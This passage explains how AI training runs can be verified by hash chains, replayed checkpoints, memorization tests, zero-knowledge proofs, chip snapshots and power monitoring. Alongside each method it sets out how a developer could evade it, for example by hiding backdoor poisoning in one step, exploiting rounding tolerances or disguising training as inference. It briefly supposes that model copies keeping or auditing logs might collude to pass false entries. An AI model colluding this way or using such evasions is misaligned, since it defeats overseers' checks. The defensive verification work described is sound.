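If the developer is honest, this case is easier than that of a dishonest company, because the developer can act as an outside party. It can send each top hash to a machine the model has no permission to use, and employees can check the log against the copies there. The model could still omit an action or describe it falsely, as a dishonest company could.

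The developer also has to be careful about which tasks it gives to copies of the same model. Suppose it has ten cosigners, requires seven signatures, and lets the model run four of the cosigners. Those four would be enough for a split view if the copies cooperated, or if an intruder found an instruction that misled them all. The developer should count them as one party when it estimates how many cosigners could fail together. It should take the same care in choosing auditors. If a model keeps the log, another copy auditing it may have the same reasons to overlook a false entry as the copy that wrote it.

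## Truth of the entries: checking a logged training run against its checkpoints

A log can be unaltered and still false. If a developer trains on forbidden data but logs the hash of a permitted dataset, the log will pass every check by the cosigners.

False entries were less of a problem for Chubb's detector. A lever lifted too far tripped it directly, so a jam had a physical cause inside the lock, even if the cause was a clerk using the wrong key. Software writes the entries in a training log, and the developer can make it write anything, so an inspector has to test the entries against other evidence. Because training is a calculation, the inspector can repeat part of it and check whether the result matches the log.

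### A chain of checkpoints

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* proposes a chain of hashes for models that keep learning while in use. It would work equally well for an ordinary training run. If Wₜ stands for the weights after step t and Bₜ for the batch of data in that step, the links are

h₀ = Hash(W₀)  and  hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ)).

Changing W₃ in a ten-step record changes h₃ and every later hash through h₁₀. According to the paper, a validator who checks the last hash has therefore certified the integrity of the entire history.

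This is true only if he already held the genuine h₁₀. Otherwise the developer can replace W₃, recompute h₃ through h₁₀ and hand over an internally consistent chain.

Even a hash received early does not guarantee that the entries are true. The formula includes the weights Wₜ and the batch Bₜ, but it does not require that training on Bₜ turned Wₜ₋₁ into Wₜ. A developer could pair ten sets of random numbers with ten batches of encyclopedia articles, and the chain would still pass every check.

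The paper describes a similar fraud, in which a firm logs the hash of harmless "decoy" weights while its customers use a different model. It suggests signing each of the model's answers together with the declared hash. A validator could then send test questions and compare the answers with those of the declared model. The questions must stay secret, or the firm could train its real model to answer them as the decoy would. The paper also proves that some changes to the weights will always be too small for such a test to detect. At best, the test shows that the firm is running the model it logged, but not how the firm trained it.

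### Replaying part of a run

A verifier can check the training itself by replaying some of it. The developer commits to its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier picks a few segments of the run at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the logged batches and compares the result with the logged checkpoint at the end. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as Proof-of-Learning, a way to settle who had done the work of training a model.

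The developer must commit to all the segments before learning which ones the verifier will pick. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, suggest choosing the segments with a random value that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

Suppose a run contains k false steps and the verifier replays each step with probability p. As with Chrome's random checks of certificates, his chance of catching at least one is

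1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If he instead draws exactly m = pn of the n steps, without repeats, the chance is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The difference is usually negligible. With 10,000 steps, 100 of them false, and a 1 percent replay, the two formulas give 63.4 and 63.6 percent.

Developers can rarely save a checkpoint at every step. A model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 checkpoints of the weights alone would need 81 terabytes. The verifier therefore has to replay whole segments between checkpoints, and the chance of catching false steps depends on how they are distributed across the segments. The table assumes segments of 50 steps and a verifier who replays 1 percent of the segments.

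| Number of false steps | Chance of detection if each is in a different segment | Chance of detection if they fill whole segments |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 250 | 92% | 5% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

Replay therefore works well against a developer that faked much of its run, but poorly against one that tampered with it once. As few as 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor. A GPT-2 model that researchers trained to test such checks processed 491,520 tokens, or word fragments, in each step, so a single step could hold all 250 documents if each were about a thousand tokens long. If the documents still planted a backdoor when concentrated in one step, replaying 1 percent of the steps would miss them 99 times out of 100.

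### Rounding errors and the tolerance

Replaying a training run faithfully rarely produces exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounded total depends on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, it gets 1. The GPUs that train models split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time, and another type of GPU may divide the sum differently.

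The verifier therefore has to accept a result that is close enough. Let w be the weights at the start of a segment, w′ the logged weights at its end and ŵ the weights he gets from his replay. Nguyen and colleagues compute

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. An error of 0 is an exact match. An error of 1 means that the logged result is as far from the replayed one as the weights moved during the whole segment. The verifier accepts the segment if e is below a tolerance δ.

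To choose the tolerance δ, Nguyen and colleagues had the verifier train a separate model, replay parts of that run and multiply the largest error by ten. For one kind of image classifier, the resulting tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. With a tolerance of 0.84, logged weights could pass the check even if they differed considerably from the replayed ones.

A cheat can use this room even when δ is small. At δ = 0.05, he can shift the weights at the end of each segment by about 5 percent of the distance they moved in that segment, in any direction, and start the next segment from there. His shifts can all point the same way, unlike honest rounding errors, which point in many directions and partly cancel. After 20 segments, the shifts could add up to as much movement as a whole segment of training, if the training in between did not undo them.

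A developer could avoid the tolerance by making its GPUs always add in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured the resulting slowdown in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). On eight GPUs training a model with 7 billion weights, each step took longer by 1.6 percent for texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent for texts of 8,192. The slowdown may be greater for runs that split each layer among several GPUs, because the settings that make the results repeatable reduced the speed of communication between GPUs by 64 to 89 percent in one operation that such runs depend on.

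Exact matching would also cause false alarms. GPUs occasionally corrupt a number without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this happens 100 to 1,000 times while training a 405-billion-weight model.

### How often replay caught a fake

Nguyen and colleagues tested replay on three types of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The networks classified particle physics data, told cats from dogs, or compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. The verifier replayed ten 50-step segments from each run.

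Replay detected every run in which the cheat had corrupted at least 10 percent of the training data or reversed the sign of at least 10 percent of the gradient values. Both attacks affected the whole run, so any segment the verifier drew would fail. Fabrication, in which the cheat stopped training early and logged the same checkpoint for the remaining steps, was harder to detect. If the cheat fabricated a share s of the segments, the probability that ten random draws all miss them should be about (1 − s)¹⁰.

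| Share of the run fabricated | Expected to pass | Physics data, passed | Cats and dogs, passed | Handwritten digits, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The system rejected no honest runs on physics data or digits, but it rejected 4.4 percent of those on cats and dogs, where the rounding errors were largest. The loose tolerance for the cat and dog networks also let through a partly fake segment, in which the cheat had trained for only 35 of the 50 steps. The segment's error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

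SciCheck also has a statistical test, which compares the size and spread of the gradients in the submitted run with those in the verifier's own run. It could not detect fabrication, because the cheating trainer had copied his figures from the honest part of the run. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the detectors ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The trainer also reports the gradient figures himself, so he could submit a set from an honest run.

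The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, and the verifier's own run took up most of that time. Replaying the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds. No regulator could train its own copy of every large model, but it might be able to replay segments if it had another way to set the tolerance. Replaying 29 segments instead of ten would catch 95 percent of runs in which a tenth of the segments were fake. A single altered segment would still usually escape detection. With ten draws, the chance of finding it was 1.5 to 12 percent, depending on the length of the run.

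Nguyen and colleagues also point out that their procedure doesn't check whether each segment starts where the previous one ended, or whether the last one ends in the submitted model. A trainer could therefore submit the segments of an honest run together with a different model. Comparing the hashes at the joins would prevent this.

### Forged data and the tests against it

Replay confirms that the logged data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but somebody could still have invented the data afterward to fit the checkpoints. The simplest forgery is to claim that training started from the finished weights and took no steps. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes more capable attacks on Proof-of-Learning that other researchers published in 2022. In some, the attacker crafted artificial data that moved the weights from one chosen checkpoint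 to another during a replay. In others, the attacker faked a modest share of the checkpoints, knowing that the verifier could replay only a few.

Choi and colleagues' answer was a set of checks called Proof-of-Training-Data. To prevent forged data, the developer must derive a random seed from the dataset itself:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r).

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents and r is a number the developer may choose. A public procedure turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing even a comma in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order. To make a document that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. Those weights depend on the seed, which the forger cannot compute until he has finished all the documents.

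To find invented checkpoints without replaying every segment, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. They measure this memory of a document d at a checkpoint with weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In their experiments, M was on average highest just after the segment that contained the document and then faded. If checkpoint 7 shows no special memory of the text logged for segment 7, the developer probably didn't train on that text there.

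This takes much less computing than replay, because the verifier only has to run the model. Testing 1 percent of the data in every segment would take about 1.3 percent of the computing used in the original training. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the tests exposed checkpoints made by averaging others, and transcripts that joined the beginning of one run to the end of another. They could also distinguish honestly reported segments from ones in which the trainer had secretly skipped 5 percent of the data.

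Secret additions are harder to detect, because the verifier cannot test whether the model has memorized text he doesn't know about. Large additions move the weights noticeably further than usual, as happened when the training data included 50 percent more of the same kind of text or an extra 5 percent of computer code from GitHub. But a developer hiding a backdoor would add far less. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss small additions and small direct changes to the weights, either of which could create a backdoor.

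The seed also requires a complete dataset before training starts. This defense therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training material during training. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training, so this gap is large.

### Training Witnesses

By 2026 the main practical obstacle was the cost of saving enough checkpoints. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced it by recording a short fingerprint of the weights at every step and replaying some steps immediately, on the developer's own machines. For each step, their software does the following:

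1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data before the update.
2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It computes a random number from the record so far, which selects about one step in a hundred for replay.
4. If it has selected the step, it repeats the update and compares the results.

The trainer has to commit to the outcome before the software selects which steps to replay, so the trainer cannot cheat only on steps that won't be replayed. The software links the records in a chain of hashes, signs each with a new key and destroys the old key. An outside verifier checks the finished record without doing any training.

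The fingerprint of the weights is called a sketch. The software multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result. Take a row of only three weights and a sketch with one column:

sketch = (w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃) / 3.

Changing any one weight alters the sketch, so a cheat has to change at least two to keep it the same, for example by raising w₁ by 2 and lowering w₂ by 1. With l columns instead of one, he has to change at least l + 1 weights in the same row, which leaves more altered weights for the replay to detect.

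With the system running, training a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma call it the first such system to work at this scale with practical overheads. When they replayed 1 percent of updates, the system almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted at levels earlier research had found sufficient for effective poisoning.

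The false data was spread evenly through the run, which is the easiest case for random replay to detect. If a developer instead tampers with the data in a single update, the software has only a 1 percent chance of selecting that update.

The researchers also tried to defeat the sketch. They took a model with 100 million weights and searched for changes that would alter its behavior on chosen texts while leaving the sketch the same. The sketch detected every altered model they reported, and suppressing the difference in the sketch made the attack much less effective. This is encouraging, but the designers ran these attacks themselves, and a developer with more at stake might find a better one.

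Their mathematical guarantee is far weaker than the test results. In the worst case, a cheat's changes are invisible to the sketch and confined to one row. When the software replays an update, it compares just one randomly chosen weight directly, so it would have to pick one of those few. With a sketch of 100 columns, a model of 2.02 billion weights and a 1 percent replay, the guaranteed chance of catching such an update is

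0.01 × 101 / 2,020,000,000,

or about one in two billion. The case for the system therefore rests on its experiments.

It also depends on a program called the attestor, which holds the signing keys and runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma tested an obfuscated version, whose code is deliberately hard to read. They assume that the trainer cannot forge the attestor's behavior, copy its code or modify it unnoticed. Part of the attestor has to run alongside the trainer's own software, and they describe the protection there as "best-effort".

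This may be good enough for their main purpose, a public leaderboard on which researchers can show what data they used. But it is a weak basis for regulating a large AI company, whose engineers could study the program in private for as long as they liked, whereas the convict at Portsmouth had only two or three months with his sample lock. If the engineers extracted the attestor's keys, they could sign a record of a run that never took place.

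### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography could replace the obfuscated program. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret data used in it. A developer could prove that a logged training step followed from the logged data and weights while keeping both confidential.

Such proofs take a lot of computing. One existing system needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that verifying a whole training run this way would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training. Existing systems also use exact arithmetic instead of the rounded arithmetic of GPUs, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one the GPUs performed.

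In June 2026 the same researchers proposed a design that proves only samples of the calculation but reproduces the GPU's rounding exactly. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and model design, then publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Outside devices separately hash the traffic between the developer's machines. Without these devices, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a calculation it had never performed. Later, an inspector picks values at random and requires the developer to prove that they are correct.

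Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated the costs for a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic and hashing during training | $2 million to $10 million |
| Proof of one operation | up to about $12 |
| Proof of one complete training step | about $14,000 |
| Suggested mix of proofs for 100,000 steps | about $326,000 |

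The suggested mix covers only ten complete steps, along with thousands of single operations. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost about $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. Like replay, this method therefore checks only a random sample and would probably miss a single false step.

Even the proof of a complete step relies on samples. The inspector checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers in each large matrix of results. He is practically certain to find an error if at least 1 percent of the numbers are wrong, but his chance is under 5 percent if only one in 100,000 is wrong.

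The researchers expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and special verification chips to take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic, which nobody had done even for a model with a million weights. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their weights for each token, and many leading models rely on both.

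### Signing what goes in and what comes out

Provenance systems record which files went into each stage of development and which came out, without repeating or proving the calculation. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that hashes these files and runs each stage inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even its operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware signs a record of the stage. Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a customer can trace a finished model back through earlier stages to its data. In the paper's tests, fine-tuning two kinds of small language model took less than 8 percent longer with Atlas than without it.

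If the hardware is sound, Atlas protects the whole run, whereas replay could miss a false step that was not sampled for checking. A signature from ordinary software would not provide this protection. For example, someone who controlled the AIBoMGen platform could train on other data and sign the expected hash.

A determined developer may be able to defeat the hardware too. Spoczynski and colleagues include dishonest model-makers among their adversaries but leave out physical attacks on the equipment and side channels, which leak information through things like timing or power use. A developer that keeps the computers in its own building has the best opportunity for both. Spoczynski and colleagues also report difficulties in extending the protection from ordinary processors to GPUs, which do most of the computation in training a large model.

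Neither Atlas nor a replay can expose documents that someone poisoned before Atlas hashed the dataset, because the developer did train on them. The inspector would have to search the data for the poison. Liu and Sharma's system records hashes of short overlapping passages, which let him check whether the developer trained on a particular exam question or copyrighted page. But he needs to have the passage already, and he is unlikely to have a copy of a poisoned document.

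## Completeness: computing that was never logged

An inspector can replay part of a training run only if the developer logged it. If the developer trains a second model on machines it never mentions, the inspector has no reason to look for that model.

A log is complete if it records every run, so that the absence of an entry means no run took place. Hashes and Merkle trees cannot show that a log is complete because they can only protect data that somebody submitted, just as Chubb's detector could only detect tampering through the keyhole.

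To check completeness, an inspector needs to measure something that doesn't depend on the log. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks, a great deal of electricity and heavy traffic between machines, even if the developer records none of it.

### Accounting for chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to use such a count, called compute accounting. The inspector multiplies the number of chips by the hours in a period, subtracts the chip-hours whose use he has verified, and checks whether a forbidden run would fit into the rest.

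Suppose a developer has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the inspector can confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, 300,000 remain unexplained. A run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations needs about 2.8 million chip-hours on these chips even at full speed, so it would not fit in one month's unexplained hours. But if 300,000 hours went unexplained every month, the developer could finish the run within ten months, so the inspector has to keep a running total of unexplained hours.

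The chips' work is also hard to measure exactly. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could exploit this difference, for instance by describing hidden training as repeated calculations.

Electricity use is a rough check on the number of chips at a site. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A site that declares 10,000 of them should therefore use about 13 megawatts. If it uses 16, the extra power could run about 2,300 undeclared chips. The check is less reliable at a site that mixes old and new chips or runs other computers, and it doesn't show what the declared chips are doing.

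### Snapshots the owner does not choose

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having the chips keep a record of their own. (Chinchilla is a language model of 2022.) The scheme has six steps:

1. Chip factories enter each chip's unique number in a directory, which then follows the chip from owner to owner.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy.
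3. The firmware hashes the copy. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts.
4. The owner keeps a training transcript for every run.
5. The inspector picks chips at random from the directory, checks their numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes.
6. For each hash, the owner must produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. The inspector tests the transcript, for example by replaying parts of it, and checks whether the run broke any rules.

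Unlike an ordinary log, this scheme leaves the owner of an undeclared run with snapshots, saved by his chips, that none of his declared runs can explain. Shavit compares the scheme to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

The snapshots have to be taken at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would check the transcript on a computer cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector would learn whether the transcript passed but would not see the data.

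A large model does not fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it, though that piece may have millions or billions of weights. An innocent run would practically never produce the same piece by chance. It is harder to tell whether an owner could deliberately construct a false transcript that fits the piece, and Shavit left that question open. The memorization tests that Shavit later developed with Choi and Duvenaud partly answer it.

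### How many samples an inspector needs

Suppose a share f of all snapshots comes from an undeclared run and the inspector examines n snapshots at random. As with replayed training steps, his chance of drawing at least one from that run is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1 percent, 300 samples give him a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Three hundred samples work about as well for ten million snapshots as for a hundred thousand, provided that 1 percent still come from the hidden run. But a run of a given size makes up a smaller share of a larger fleet's work. With ten times as many chips, f falls to 0.1 percent, and an inspector who takes 300 samples catches the run only 26 percent of the time. The inspector would need about 3,000 samples to restore the original chance of catching it.

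The calculation assumes that the directory lists every chip, that every chip takes honest snapshots, and that the owner cannot influence which ones the inspector draws. It also assumes that the inspector recognizes every undeclared snapshot he draws. If false transcripts caused him to miss half of them, his chance of finding at least one with 300 samples would drop from 95 to 78 percent.

In Shavit's own calculation, inspectors sample chips, and a sampled chip may not have saved a snapshot during the run. If each chip saves an average of λ snapshots a day, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−30λ). Shavit suggests one snapshot every ten days (λ = 0.1), which makes that chance 95 percent. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days.

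| Limit on the size of a run, in operations | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A snapshot from before a run passes the limit can't prove that the run exceeded it, since the owner might have stopped the run at that point.

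Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, which is fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

An owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to find each one. But several owners could each lend a few chips to a shared run, so that it used only a small share of each fleet. Shavit proposes sampling all the owners' chips as if they belonged to one owner, which requires more inspections.

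### Methods outside the chip

Scher and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rated the feasibility of logging weights on the chip as medium and expected development to take one to five years. They thought the method was worth trying on existing chips but would be more convincing on chips with strong tamper protection. They gave similar rough ratings to several alternatives.

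| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips in a data center by their unique numbers | High | Under 1 year |
| Account for chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Allow only slow connections between small groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Compare power use with a recording of permitted work | High | Under 2 years |
| Put a secure processor beside each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure | Medium | 2–5 years |

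Slow connections have an advantage over the other methods because the inspector only has to show that a large run was impossible, not find out what every chip did. The owner would arrange the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange gradients, which are about as large as the model, while chips that answer users' questions mainly send text. The inspector could check the cabling and install cameras without seeing any code.

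Limiting bandwidth may not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. The limit could also block permitted work that needs more bandwidth, such as processing video.

### Chips missing from the register

A random sample from a chip register cannot include a chip that was never registered. Shavit would register chips at the factories, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. If a chip later disappeared, its last recorded holder would have to account for it.

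This does not cover the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that manufacturers had already sold by then. A developer that collected enough of them could train a model using only unregistered chips. The size of this old stock therefore sets a lower limit on the size of the runs that the scheme can reliably detect.

Newer chips are also smuggled on a large scale, which undermines American export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses ways of verifying where chips are. In one method, servers at known locations send a signal to the chip and time its reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip must sign the reply with a secret key, but a smuggler who extracts the key can have another machine answer from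 the approved location.

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, but the final text had not yet appeared.

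The version that a House committee passed in March would give the government a year to impose the requirement. It would also accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" in place of a technical device. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits need not be random, so a smuggler who knew the date of an audit could prepare for it.

Even with random audits, the law would only partly solve the problem of unlogged training. It concerns where chips are rather than what they compute, and it doesn't apply to chips that never leave the United States.

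### Altered firmware

An owner might keep every chip on the register but install firmware that takes no snapshots. Shavit proposes chips that run only firmware signed by their maker, and a rule that makers sign only versions that take snapshots. The chips must also block any return to versions from before the rule. An owner could still delay the update until just before an inspection, so each chip would have to report in advance that the update was installed.

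Shavit acknowledges that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections. The scheme then relies on tamper evidence. Most attacks on a chip's hardware damage it, and an inspector could look for the damage, especially if the chip came in packaging that shows interference. To hide a run, the owner would have to alter every chip used in it without leaving a visible mark, because the inspector would need to find only one altered chip.

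The odds favor the inspector only if he can recognize an altered chip. Johnston's team defeated every seal it tested, so tamper-evident packaging would need the same kind of hostile testing before anyone relied on it. Scher and Thiergart also consider an enclosure that destroys the chip when somebody breaks in. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it is one to five years away.

A chipmaker could also help the owner by signing firmware that contains a hidden way to switch off the logging. Shavit suggests publishing the design of the chip's security hardware so that rival governments can examine it, but does not claim that this would stop every such attack.

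### One large run declared as many

If the rules apply only to runs above a certain size, a developer could divide a large run into ten smaller ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. Every log entry might accurately describe its run's data and steps, and only the claim that the runs were separate would be false.

Shavit would require each run to begin with random weights generated from a seed, as in the later Proof-of-Training-Data checks. Already trained weights would not match the seed. Developers have good reasons to continue from an existing model, as in fine-tuning, so the rule would need an exception. The developer could name the earlier model and add the operations used to train it to the new run's total.

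Dividing a run among several cloud companies is another way to stay below a reporting limit. Snapshots would still work, because each chip takes them wherever it is. Without snapshots, the companies would have to combine their records, and each would first need to know which of its customers were training models.

### Training disguised as inference

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, uses the same chips as training and much of the same arithmetic. A developer could therefore train a new model and claim that its chips were serving customers.

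Training and inference still differ physically. Inference needs only a forward pass, while training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and an update of the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these differences in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then devised 20 families of disguise and tested the software on each without first giving it examples from that family. It detected at least 90 percent of the training in 15 families, but only 43 percent in the hardest. That disguise mixed inference with brief LoRA updates, a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights.

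The owner's software reports these readings, so a dishonest owner could invent them or replay readings recorded during legitimate work. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would prevent this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a current probe, which an inspector could own, around a chip's power cables. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to their software.

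The update causes a brief dip in power that reveals training. Disguising the dip slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to recognize, with detection rates of 48 to 88 percent depending on the model. Adding a rule specifically for detecting the dip raised those rates to at least 98 percent. An inspector would need access to the building, probably all the time, and a way to stop the owner from tampering with the probe.

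Both teams trained their software on examples of disguises, so a new disguise might fool it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a monitor trained only on the declared work, which flags anything that looks different. It flagged training hidden among inference in all 188 episodes, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of running only the declared work.

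That is impressive for a single chip running a small model, but with one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data center with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A usable system would probably have to respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as they should during a large run.

The monitor also depends on a recording of only the declared work, which the inspector has to make on the owner's machines. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. In a test where training and inference shared the chip, the monitor then missed all the training and raised no alarm.

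Like the Albuquerque lock with its broken spring, such a monitor appears to work until someone deliberately tests it. Kimpson suggests running known training to see whether the monitor reacts. In this case that test would have been falsely reassuring, because the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training. The inspector would also have to test it with disguised training.

### Coverage inside one company

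An honest company may still fail to monitor all its own runs. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Its coverage was previously incomplete.

Such a company can check for gaps more easily than an outsider, because it knows how many chips it has and which jobs it assigned to them. It could compare the chip-hours of its monitored runs with the total its clusters used, and investigate any difference. A regulator with access only to the list of monitored runs could not make that comparison.

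## Changing and copying: what access to weights leaves behind

A company can log all its training and still lose control of the finished weights. If an engineer changes a number in a weight file without permission, anyone who kept the old hash can detect the change. But the hash won't reveal that someone copied the file, because copying leaves the file unchanged.

The strong room that Hobbs opened and relocked in Great George Street held valuable papers. An inventory could have revealed that a burglar had taken a paper, but not that he had copied one by hand and put it back. Copying model weights also leaves the originals in place, so evidence of copying has to come from monitoring the ways people can read the weights and the ways data can leave the building.

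### Signing a model and checking it at loading

A hash reveals a change only if whoever loads the model knows which hash to expect. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a manifest that lists the hash of every file in the model. A model usually has several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, files from different versions could be mixed and every signature would still be valid.

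Before loading the model, the software checks the manifest's signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the one listed in the manifest. It accepts the model only if they all match. CoSAI advises doing this immediately before loading, since someone could alter a file after an earlier check. Someone could also alter the weights in the server's memory after loading, so repeating the comparison periodically while the model is in use, as Banerjee and Aarne propose, would give better protection. Ideally, they would have the hardware enforce it.

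A developer that signs everything with one long-lived key has to guard that key for years, because a thief who got hold of it could sign any model. The open-source project Sigstore avoids this with certificates that expire almost at once. Its model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in 2025, works as follows, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*:

1. The training software proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
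2. It signs the model.
3. It enters the signature and the certificate in a public log.
4. It stores the model together with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry, so that users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

The public log indirectly guards against a rogue insider releasing a model as if the company had signed it. An insider who can run the company's training software may obtain a genuine certificate, but doing so leaves a public entry that he cannot delete. Someone at the company then has to notice that the entry matches no planned release, much as a bank has to look for certificates it never requested. If the insider is the only person who reads the log, the entry may go unnoticed.

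NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its main catalog since March 2025, and anyone who downloads one can check the file against its signature. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, so they can't hash them. The company that develops a closed model may also prefer a private log, to avoid announcing unreleased models. The company's administrators could rewrite that log unless outsiders cosigned it.

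### Very large files and swapped weights

A processor core that hashes a gigabyte a second would need about 33 minutes to check the Allen Institute's 1,863 GiB checkpoint. Sixteen cores working on separate pieces, as CoSAI recommends, could finish in about two minutes if the disks can supply the data that fast. Because the manifest lists a hash for each file, a server can also skip checking files it does not intend to load.

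Developers often convert finished weights to a more compact number format before customers use them. The converted file has a different hash and needs a new signature, which should refer to the old one. An attacker might substitute another model at this point, because everyone expects the hash to change. If the conversion gives the same result each time, a second person can repeat it and compare the results.

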